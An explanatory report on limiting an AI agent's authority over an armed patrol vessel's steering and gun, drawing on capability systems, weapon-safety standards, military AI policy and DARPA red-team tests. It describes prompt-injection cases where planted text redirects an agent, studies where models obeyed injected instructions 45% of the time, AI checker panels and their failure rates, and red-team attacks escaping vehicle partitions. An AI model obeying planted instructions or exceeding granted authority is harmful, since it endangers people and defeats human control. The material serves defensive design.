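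The patrol vessel might have a maintenance program that takes a sensor out of service whenever it receives a fault report. The agent might be allowed to report faults because it reads the sensors. An attacker who controls the agent reports a fault in the gun-angle sensor. The maintenance program is on that sensor's access list, so it can shut the sensor down. The interlock then has no angle to check and does not release the gun. The agent has blocked a lawful shot without any right over the interlock.

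Comparing the matrix before and after would not reveal such a route. Harrison and colleagues describe a form of indirect reading, in which one subject reads a file through another that has the right to it. Their command gives the first subject the right and immediately deletes it, so the matrix ends up unchanged.

Capabilities help because each one combines the name of an object with the right to use it. The designer can require a shutdown request to include the requester's own capability for the sensor. The agent has no such capability, so the maintenance program cannot carry out its request. A hurried programmer might let the program use its own capability instead, which would defeat the protection.

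An AI agent can also be the deputy. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot carrying medicine to Station 101. Through its camera, the robot reads a notice that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The robot is allowed to move around the corridor and can reach Station 103 without hitting anything, so the new plan would pass a physical safety check, even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

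The defence labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or the camera, and lists which sources may change which parts of a mission. Only the operator or a supervisor can set the destination. The label records where a value entered the system but does not verify that the value is true. On the patrol vessel, the agent could learn about a new buoy from a port notice, but the notice could not change the vessel's patrol area.

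### The right to inhibit

Designers may grant the right to inhibit too freely because stopping a gun sounds safe. In the table, only the captain and weapons officer have an explicit right to inhibit the gun. But the engineer can also stop it by changing sensor settings, and the helmsman or the agent can stop it by choosing a heading that puts the wheelhouse in the line of fire. All five can therefore prevent the gun from firing, although firing it normally requires only two particular people.

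If each of the five powers wrongly blocks 1% of lawful shots, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of lawful shots fail. An enemy needs to influence only one of the five to block a lawful shot. Chepuri and Srivastava accordingly count repeated false warnings that keep a robot stopped as a violation of its mission, even though the robot harms nobody.

A good reason to let the agent inhibit the gun is that it may notice a fishing boat behind the target before the officer does. But the same right would let anyone who can plant text in the agent's inputs disarm the ship. The designer could let the agent propose a hold, which appears as a warning, or impose one that lapses after a few seconds unless the officer confirms it. A wrong warning would then cause a short delay. That delay could still matter against a missile, so the designer might disallow these holds in the defensive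 mode.

Requiring two people to approve a shot has a similar drawback. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 1% of unauthorised requests and wrongly refuses, or fails to answer, 1% of lawful ones.

| Rule | Unauthorised requests that pass | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two approvers | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three approvers | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Compared with a single approver, requiring two makes unauthorised shots a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the number of legitimate shots blocked. Requiring any two of three approvers improves on a single approver in both respects, but requires another qualified person on watch. These results assume that the approvers make mistakes independently. A third approver adds little if all three are looking at the same false track on the same display.

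### Lending authority and taking it back

When the helmsman hands over to the agent, the ship can give the agent narrower authority than the helmsman's, such as headings within 30 degrees of the planned route and speeds up to 12 knots, for half an hour. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies a useful rule to AI advisers in industrial plants. An adviser's authority may shrink when evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal, but it cannot grow just because the AI claims to need more.

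Expiry limits the damage from a forgotten grant, but on a moving ship the designer must also decide who takes over when the grant expires. If the agent's right to steer expires halfway through a turn and nobody takes the helm, the rudder stays where it is and the ship circles. The navigation computer should warn the crew before the grant expires and show which console will receive the helm. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console was steering shortly before a collision.

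Revocation is simple with an access list because the subsystem just deletes a name. It is harder with capabilities because a holder may have passed copies to others. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the agent a handle instead of the real credential. The handle works only through a broker, a separate program that requires a fresh single-use permit for each protected action. To withdraw authority, the broker stops issuing permits. The broker becomes part of the trusted computing base, and if it fails, the agent cannot take any protected action.

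Restoring authority after a fault has its own risks. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that an agent suspend an action when the system cannot establish authority for it from current conditions, and resume when the system can. In 2026 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, warned about software that restores full permission as soon as a radio link or target track recovers. An enemy who can jam a signal may also be able to let it return for a few seconds at a chosen moment. A ship could require the signal to stay steady for a time, or a person to confirm it, before the gun regains its permissions.

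An emergency override sets aside a safeguard when following it would be worse than ignoring it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but never in. An override can also work in only one direction. The helmsman should always be able to take the helm from the agent, but never the other way round.

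An override on the interlock is more dangerous because it adds another route to firing. The table therefore requires the captain and the weapons officer to use it together. The designer could also let them override only conditions whose violation would not endanger the ship, such as a rule that the target's track must be less than three seconds old. The rule against firing across the ship's own deck would have no override. Each override should expire after one shot and be logged.

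### Permission outside the model

Many AI systems are trained to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker may be able to talk the model out of refusing. Several proposals from 2026 therefore leave the decision to a separate program. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, supports this separation on the grounds that neither a model's confidence nor hardware controllers can fully determine whether an action should go ahead.

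*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets out the basic arrangement, in which the AI model picks an action from a fixed list, a program that contains no AI accepts or denies it, and another program carries it out. The paper's theorem is that nothing the model writes can make the system carry out a denied action, provided that the checking program is correct and sees every request. The checking program will still accept a foolish action if the rules allow it.

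Chepuri and Srivastava tested a gate of this type with two AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. A person signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and the gate checks each proposed action against the mission. In 240 trials with planted instructions, the models followed the instructions 109 times (45%), and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked eleven hand-built attacks on the signatures and rules. The tests used no robot or simulator. The trials are better evidence about the models than about the gate, because a fixed rule should catch any destination that differs from the signed one. A signature also does not show that the mission is sensible.

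An action-scoped grant allows only one action, unlike a signed mission, which may allow hundreds. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how such a grant could work. A checker examines an action once every detail is filled in and issues a grant for exactly that action. It denies the grant if evidence is missing, outdated or conflicting. The grant ends when it is used, expires or is revoked. For the gun, a grant might cover one burst at track 17 within the next ten seconds, and a change of target would require a new grant.

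In the paper's tests, a small program for financial transfers gave the specified result in all 34 checks of its decisions and all 15 checks of how grants begin and end. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded. In 100 races between using a grant and revoking it, no transfer took place after a revocation. The last result would matter for a gun, because an officer may cancel an order at the moment it takes effect. But the program ran in one computer's memory, and the paper leaves physical machines to future work.

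Fixed rules cannot be used to judge whether an allowed action is wise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) assigns that judgement to a panel of AI checkers, which can approve a change but cannot carry it out. He and Yu wrote 500 artificial scenarios about managing cloud computers, used 100 for calibration and tested on the rest, leaving out ambiguous cases. A single AI model reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. Panels that combined different models and specialist roles approved 0.3%, while rejecting 3.1% of the safe ones. Panels of copies of one compact model approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes, so adding checkers did not help when they shared the same weaknesses. In a simulation where all the checkers failed together, the mixed panels approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes.

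The mixed panels took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is quick for a cloud administrator, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in 4 seconds. *LEASH* (2026) reports longer delays in robotics. In early tests, a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, took about 20 seconds for each check, and a task needed at least ten checks. The researchers switched to models that only score predefined questions. They also added a check just before irreversible steps, such as releasing an object, because a step may become unsafe after the first approval.

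Other proposals cover cases where a command cannot be clearly authorised. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can authorise, reject or defer a command, and defers whenever a critical fact is unknown. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, proposes a hold before any high-stakes military action, with the system aborting if authorisation does not arrive within a set time. Oktenli points out that many permitted steps can add up to a harmful result, and that a gate that checks each step separately would miss this. On the patrol vessel, eighteen permitted turns of 5 degrees would put the ship at right angles to its course. He reports no test of the measures he proposes.

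### When inaction is dangerous

Stopping by default can kill people. A ship may hit another vessel while waiting for permission to turn, or sink while waiting for permission to shoot. A moving ship stays on its course while a command is being checked, and that may be the most dangerous option. At 15 knots, it travels about 150 metres during a 20-second check.

The best reply is to choose a different default for each subsystem. Let p be the probability that action is needed when authority is in doubt, A the harm from acting wrongly and N the harm from wrongly doing nothing. Acting causes less expected harm when:

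p > A / (A + N)

If a mistaken shot is 100 times as bad as a missed one, the gun should fire only when p exceeds about 99%. If a missed turn is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the ship should turn whenever p exceeds about 1%. Nobody knows these harms precisely, but the formula shows why one rule cannot suit both subsystems. The vessel's defaults might look like this.

| Subsystem | Default when authority is in doubt | Reason |
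|---|---|---|
| Weapon controller and interlock | Hold fire | Nobody can undo a shot |
| Steering | Return the helm to the crew; avoid collisions until they take it | The ship keeps moving |
| Engines | Keep enough power to steer | A rudder needs water flowing past it |
| Sensors | Keep running on the last approved settings | Every other decision depends on them |
| Log | Keep recording | Investigators need the record |

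ADMITBench, by Misra and colleagues, follows similar logic. It counts holding, verifying and passing a decision to a person as valid actions, but an unsafe delay can make a recommendation fail. The evaluator fixes how far ahead to look, so an AI system cannot hide the consequences of waiting by choosing a shorter period. The framework covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues have not yet published results for any AI model.

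Self-defence is harder, because the gun holds fire by default and the ship may have only seconds to respond. The captain can approve the gun's defensive mode in advance for a set area and period. The interlock still holds fire without that approval, but nobody has to give it while a missile is approaching. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano go further. They argue that last-moment approval comes too late, because the AI has by then chosen which options the human sees, and that commanders should build their intent into the software from the start. Their proposal is also untested, and it would put the commander's limits inside the system that an attacker may try to manipulate.

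Approval in advance only partly answers the objection, because an enemy who can make the ship's sensor data appear unreliable can still trigger the default and stop the gun from firing. If the designer instead lets the gun fire when the data appear unreliable, the same interference could cause it to shoot down an airliner.

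## Weapon-safety rules and the experience behind them

Designers of nuclear weapons have had to guard against both wrongful action and wrongful refusal for decades. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes the "always/never" rule followed at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons: the weapons must always work if the president authorises their use, and must never work otherwise. The safety standards for nuclear and conventional weapons record what engineers concluded from accidents and tests. They are good evidence about how machines fail, but weaker evidence about opponents who study a machine before attacking it.

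### Accidents that changed the rules

Crews of the first American bombs kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive and inserted it shortly before use, in some designs during the flight. From the late 1950s, factories sealed both inside the weapon. This simplified maintenance and made missile warheads practical, but it made safety depend on switches and wiring. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that designers relied on untested assumptions, such as the belief that a short circuit would disable the weapon. Some short circuits led to further faults instead.

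Four accidents exposed the problem, including one in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened and it landed with little damage, while the other broke apart. Donnell concludes that an accident may imitate normal use. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so a device that senses only the fall cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate drop.

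In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill, Indiana, and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. Wolfgang (2012) notes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated. In 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and conventional explosive in the bomber's weapons went off on impact, scattering radioactive material. Another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, and fire destroyed its four weapons. The United States ended its airborne nuclear alert the next day.

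In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability of a nuclear explosion before the launch signal. It must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident.

None of the 32 accidents that Donnell counts caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but this is weak evidence that weapons meet limits this strict. If every accident had been equally dangerous, 32 without an explosion would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an explosion per accident was below about 9%, since 0.91³² ≈ 0.05. Some of the accidents also involved bombs without their nuclear material in place, and all four described above happened before Walske set the limits.

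The limits also treat "always" and "never" differently. The weapon has to work reliably in normal conditions, but in abnormal ones, such as a fire or a crash, it only has to stay safe. A patrol vessel's gun has to work in abnormal conditions too, because fire and flooding may come during a battle, when the crew needs the gun most.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers responded with three design principles.

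**Isolation** keeps energy away from the parts of a weapon that it could set off. Designers use barriers, and switches that stay off until the right signal arrives. On the patrol vessel, the interlock isolates the gun.

**Incompatibility** means that the weapon responds only to energy or information that nothing else is likely to produce by accident. The designers introduced a unique signal to express human intent because a fire or a damaged cable is very unlikely to produce it. Wolfgang gives a common commercial supply voltage as an example of a bad choice. On the vessel, the officer's consent should likewise be more than a plain "on", which a short circuit or a restarting computer might produce.

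**Inoperability** means that a part essential to the weapon's operation fails permanently before the barriers do. Engineers call that part a weaklink and the robust barriers stronglinks. Wolfgang compares inoperability to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube breaks in a fire long before the steel around it is damaged.

Together, the principles aim to keep the weapon safe in any accident, including one nobody foresaw, which Sandia calls assured safety. Brewer prefers passive features, which are already in a safe state, to active ones, which must act in time. A physical barrier is passive and a car's air bag is active. By this standard, a program that tries to detect and stop suspicious firing requests is a weaker safeguard than an interlock that blocks every request by default.

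Brewer also describes a way to find hazards from the inside out. The analyst starts with the simplest arrangement of parts that could cause harm and lists every kind of energy or information that could set it off, then repeats this after adding each part until the design is complete. For the vessel, the analyst would start with a loaded gun and add the motors, the interlock and the weapon controller before considering the AI agent. The analyst would then treat the agent as one more source of signals to a gun whose hazards are already known.

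An intruder can still copy a signal that no accident would produce. To help keep safeguards independent, Brewer advises against storing in advance the information that expresses human intent. If the vessel's consent panel kept the officer's consent code in memory, a compromised program could send it without her. The code should come from something she brings to the panel, such as a physical key.

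### Two interlocks and a shared cause

Wolfgang explains that to limit failures to one in a million, Sandia prefers two safety subsystems in series, each failing no more than once in 1,000 times, because a single part that reliable would cost far more. The single part would also be almost impossible to verify, as engineers would need to test tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, more than the factory would ever make. Brewer describes three subsystems, one for normal conditions and two for accidents. If they are independent, the two for accidents would both fail one time in a million, and all three would fail one time in a billion.

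Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 is hard to confirm by testing. According to Brewer, about 700 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence that a subsystem meets that limit, and only for one set of conditions. A subsystem that fails once in 1,000 times would pass 700 tests in a row about half the time (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. Sandia therefore says that its engineers "assert" nuclear safety, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate department, with its own funding and managers, reviews the assertion and can challenge it.

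The vessel's builder might add a second interlock to the gun for the same reason. Suppose each interlock wrongly passes one unauthorised firing request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million requests:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each interlock's failures come from a cause they share, such as a common power supply or the same programming error. Both then fail together at this rate:

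0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

This is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times worse than independent interlocks, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Each interlock can also block a rightful command. If two interlocks fail independently and each opens for 99% of rightful commands, about 98% (0.99 × 0.99) of those commands get through both.

| Interlocks | Unauthorised requests that pass if failures are independent | Unauthorised requests that pass if 5% of failures have a common cause | Rightful commands that get through |
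|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 5 in 100,000 | 98% |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 5 in 100,000 | 97% |

If the interlocks share a cause of failure, the third one blocks another 1% of rightful commands and adds almost no protection. The builder would do better to make the first two less alike. Brewer's suggestions include different design teams, materials, locations and types of energy. On the vessel, one interlock could take the gun angle from an electronic sensor while the other used a mechanical stop on the mount. Brewer warns that engineers are tempted to claim independence without enough technical evidence.

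These figures describe accidents, and an adaptive agent or intruder can make failure more likely in two ways. First, it can keep trying. If a compromised weapon controller sends 1,000 firing requests, each with an independent 5-in-100,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%. The interlock could lock itself after several refusals, but then an attacker could block the gun by sending bad requests. Second, an attacker can look for the shared cause and trigger it deliberately, however rarely it occurs by accident. A clean record against fires, crashes and worn parts therefore does not show that the interlocks would stop such an opponent.

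### Consent and arming in conventional weapons

Standards for conventional weapons apply ideas similar to those used for nuclear weapons. MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a shell or bomb, requires at least two independent safety features. Each must be able to prevent accidental arming, and they must respond to different physical conditions. A shell's fuze, for example, might arm only after both the shock of firing and the spin from a rifled barrel. Dropping the shell would cause a shock but no spin, so the fuze would not arm.

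These separate arming events are required so that no single-point failure, whether a broken part, a stray signal or a human mistake, can arm the weapon. The patrol vessel applies the same rule to firing by separating the weapon controller from the interlock.

Under MIL-STD-1760, the American standard for electrical connections between aircraft and the weapons they carry, most orders to a weapon travel over a shared data bus, but release consent, which conveys the crew's decision, has its own line. The consent signal only allows the weapon to act on safety-critical orders that arrive over the bus. A program that takes over the bus can therefore order a release, but the weapon should not act on that order without the consent signal.

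This protection depends on what controls the consent line. If the same mission computer produces both the order and the consent, one compromised program can supply both, and the second wire adds little protection. A break in the wire also leaves a working weapon on the aircraft, and the pilot may still consent to the wrong target. The vessel's separate consent panel stops one program from supplying both signals, but the officer still needs a way to check the target without relying on the AI agent.

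### How much authority the software has

Software does not wear out, so safety engineers cannot give it a failure rate as they do for a switch. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, instead ranks each software function by how much authority it has over a hazard, using five software control categories.

| Category | Authority over the hazard | Example on the patrol vessel |
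|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in in time | AI agent steering close to rocks or other vessels |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent safeguards have time to step in | AI agent steering in open water |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Weapon controller requesting a shot |
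| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that helps an operator decide | AI agent suggesting contacts to inspect |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety-related information | Program for the crew's leave rota |

The AI agent appears three times because each category applies to a function in a particular situation. In open water the officer has time to see a bad heading and take the helm, but near rocks she may have only a few seconds, which is too little time to count as a safeguard. The agent's suggestions would move up to category 3 if officers used them to choose targets for the gun, because that category covers information used for safety-critical decisions.

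In open water, the steering function fits category 2 better than category 3. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and steering has only one, the navigation computer, which has to accept each heading before the rudder moves. The computer also checks headings against a chart, which does not show other vessels.

The category and the worst harm the function could cause determine how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. If someone could die, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of functions in categories 1 and 2, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can skip the code analysis for category 3, and both the code and design analysis for category 4.

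An AI agent fits this scheme badly. Its code mostly does arithmetic on billions of numbers the model learned in training, so a reviewer who reads every line still does not know which headings the agent will choose. The standard has no special procedure for such software. The builder's best option is to reduce the agent's authority until it falls into a lower category, for example by adding a separate collision-avoidance program that can overrule its headings. The difficult analysis then moves to that program, which is smaller and which people can read.

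MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a related instruction, on software written with the help of AI tools, that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The instruction would cover an AI tool that edits the interlock's program before the ship sails, but it gives builders no method for certifying an AI model that steers the ship.

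It can also be difficult to decide whether an updated weapon needs another safety review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. Judging whether a change is material is usually easy for a new bracket but harder for a retrained AI model, which may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test, even if its size, purpose and connections are unchanged.

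### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a design

The safety standards apply to machinery and software of all kinds, while Directive 3000.09 adds requirements about human control. The directive's first edition, from November 2012, already listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

The 2023 edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from them. Builders must also include safety devices, protection against tampering and cybersecurity to reduce the chance of unintended engagements or loss of control. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected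 against adversaries who adapt.

Another rule covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications. If an uncrewed version of the patrol vessel loses its radio link just after a remote officer has selected a hostile boat, the vessel may continue to engage that boat but must not select another by itself. To comply, the builder has to store the officer's selection where the AI agent cannot alter it and decide how long it stays valid, because an hour later the track may have passed to a fishing boat.

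The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive includes a process for approving weapons that can select targets without an operator.

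Allied rules use similarly broad terms. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, compares several of them. Since November 2024, British policy has called for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider framework refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles, agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

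NATO's principles also cover governability, which includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the patrol vessel, this is more useful to a designer than a general call for judgement, because engineers can build and test a control that removes the agent from the helm. The designer still has to decide what steers the ship after the agent is off.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that auditors found uneven compliance with separate Pentagon guidelines on AI. The directive's senior review can be waived in urgent cases. A bill in the ETO AGORA database of AI legislation would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration.

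### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum that ordered a new edition of the directive is dated 5 June 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026), so the 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, no new edition had appeared publicly, though the Pentagon may have one it has not published. In April, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI would start actions while people monitor them.

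Under the White House memorandum, the new edition must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and officials must review it every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is enough for the rudder, because the officer can notice a bad turn and reverse it, but not for the gun, because nobody can correct a shot after it leaves the barrel. A revised directive would also need to require prevention, as the nuclear principles do.

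Congress may write some of the rules itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, according to the Arms Control Association, would put the directive's review process into law. The draft's requirements for the machine are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would require that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its action, that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft nonetheless endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them.

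The Pentagon is preparing to use such weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for uncrewed forces is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Builders who supply it before a new directive appears will have to design for the 2023 edition and leave room for changes. On the patrol vessel, a later requirement for more detailed records would mostly affect software and storage, while one for a separate consent line would mean new wiring, a new panel and another round of safety tests.

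## Red-team attacks on partitioned vehicles

Weapon-safety rules developed mostly in response to accidents, but an intruder can look for weaknesses that no accident would expose. Hiring people to break partitions is therefore a more demanding test. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, did this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team attacked several vehicles. Engineers then rebuilt the vehicles' software, partly on the seL4 kernel, and the red team attacked again.

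The programme had two aircraft. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, which only they could access. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the budget for the aircraft work at $18 million over four and a half years. A second team worked on a ground robot and a heavy truck.

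### The helicopter in 2013

Little Bird is a helicopter about ten metres long that weighs about two tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the builders' final report, describes its two main computers. The flight computer reads the flight sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer receives orders from the ground station, translates them for the flight computer and manages the camera. At the start of the programme, the mission computer ran about 87,000 lines of code as a single Linux application with no partitions.

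Boeing's engineers believed that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. The red team quickly got into the helicopter's computer system and from there reached the flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that by 2013 the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. In February of that year, the team also took control of all the programme's research vehicles, which were still running ordinary software.

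### What the new mission computer had to guarantee

The builders set four requirements for the mission computer:

1. The only ground-station commands that reach the flight computer are correctly authenticated ones.
2. Cryptographic keys do not leak.
3. The flight computer receives no additional messages.
4. Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

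*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* sets out the security assumptions for the quadcopter, whose design matched the helicopter's at this level of detail. The designers assumed that the camera, its software and every outside link might be hostile, and that the cryptography worked. They excluded radio jamming and attacks that flood the link to the ground station.

The design meets all four requirements by letting the flight computer receive messages from only one source, a small program that holds the keys and checks each command. The other programs can send messages to this program but cannot read its memory. Meeting the requirements therefore depends on the partitions and this one trusted program, so the builders did not have to prove anything about the camera software.

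### Rebuilding in four steps

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter themselves. They first ran the old software unchanged on top of seL4, inside a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a complete computer. This did not improve security, because an intruder could still reach everything inside the virtual machine, but it made the next step possible.

They then split the old software between several virtual machines, each in its own partition. In the article's simplified account, one virtual machine handled the ground station, another handled navigation by camera, and a small separate program managed the network that both needed. The engineers kept the channels between partitions as narrow as they could. Smaller partitions would have isolated faults better but needed more messages and more rewriting.

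In the third step, the engineers replaced the critical parts with small programs that ran directly on seL4 without Linux. They wrote the communications, cryptography and mission-management programs in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine because rewriting it would not have been worth the effort.

Finally, the engineers assessed the whole system by considering what an attacker could do from each part. Someone who took over the network program could alter or inject packets, but could not produce a command that passed authentication. The engineers expected the camera's copy of Linux to have flaws and relied on the partition to contain them. They argued informally, without a complete proof, that the guarantees for each part made the whole aircraft secure.

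The helicopter used a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a level of authority. At most one station may control the camera, and exactly one may fly the aircraft. Boeing added a program that rejects any command above the sender's level, which is in effect an access matrix. Rockwell Collins used an automated checker to prove that the program handling flight orders receives a navigation command only when the station's level permits it. The proof applied to a simplified model in which, for example, programs never interrupted each other.

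Boeing also added a geofence, a rectangular boundary around the helicopter. The mission computer rejects any route that would cross it, and orders the helicopter to circle inside if it is about to leave. The seL4 proofs covered neither of the helicopter's computers. The engineers rewrote parts of the flight computer's software but kept its commercial operating system. The mission computer ran seL4 on an Intel processor, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, published in 2018, lists current proofs only for certain Arm processors.

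### Attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed to break in, according to DARPA. DARPA then let the team start inside the camera partition, as if it had already hacked the camera, and the team could not get out of that partition.

On 9 February 2017 the red team repeated the attack in flight, with two test pilots aboard. The team had the source code, the documentation and full control of the camera's virtual machine. During maintenance, someone had also plugged in a USB stick carrying a virus. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter had a USB port for storing flight data. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

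The helicopter results do not show which change made the difference. Between 2013 and 2017 the engineers added partitions, authentication, new code and authority checks, and replaced the processor. Authentication alone might have stopped the original attack.

An April 2017 demonstration with the quadcopter came closer to isolating the effect of the partitions. The attackers began inside the camera's virtual machine in both the secure version of the software and an insecure one. A flaw in the insecure version let them reach memory outside the virtual machine. They replaced the keys, locked out the real ground station and landed the quadcopter in "hostile" territory.

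The red team could not reach the keys on the secure version, so they tried to overload the processor. This crashed the virtual machine, which cut off their access and stopped the camera, but flight and ground control continued. The operator restarted the camera's software within seconds. The builders had chosen an insecure version with a known flaw, so the demonstration shows what isolation can prevent but not how common such flaws are.

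### Weaknesses the red team still found

DARPA says that Little Bird has "yet to be successfully hacked". The account from Draper Laboratory, the non-profit engineering laboratory that led the red team, is more cautious. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained in the vehicles at the end.

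Some of the remaining weaknesses were in the specifications. The team found a way to make one aircraft violate its geofence. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software modelled braking poorly. Suppose a robot travels at 4 metres per second and its software uses a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is v²/2a, so the software calculates 2 metres. If the real deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4 metres. It could hit a wall even though its software met the specification, and no partition would prevent this.

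Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope early on. The team also found that engineers who were not experts in the tools sometimes overestimated the tools' guarantees. This is a problem for any plan to use the method widely, because most builders will not be experts.

DARPA's statement and Draper's findings can both be true if "hacked" means escaping from a partition or taking over the flight controls. For a crew, though, a vehicle that leaves its permitted area has failed even if every partition holds. Draper does not say whether the aircraft that violated its geofence was Little Bird or the quadcopter.

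### DEF CON and the Army's MRZR

DARPA later offered the quadcopter to hackers at the DEF CON hacking conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that a red team had hijacked a conventional version through its camera, but that the hackers at the conference could not break the HACMS version. The result is useful because these hackers came from outside the programme. DARPA's account gives no details of how many people tried, how long they had or what access they started with, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

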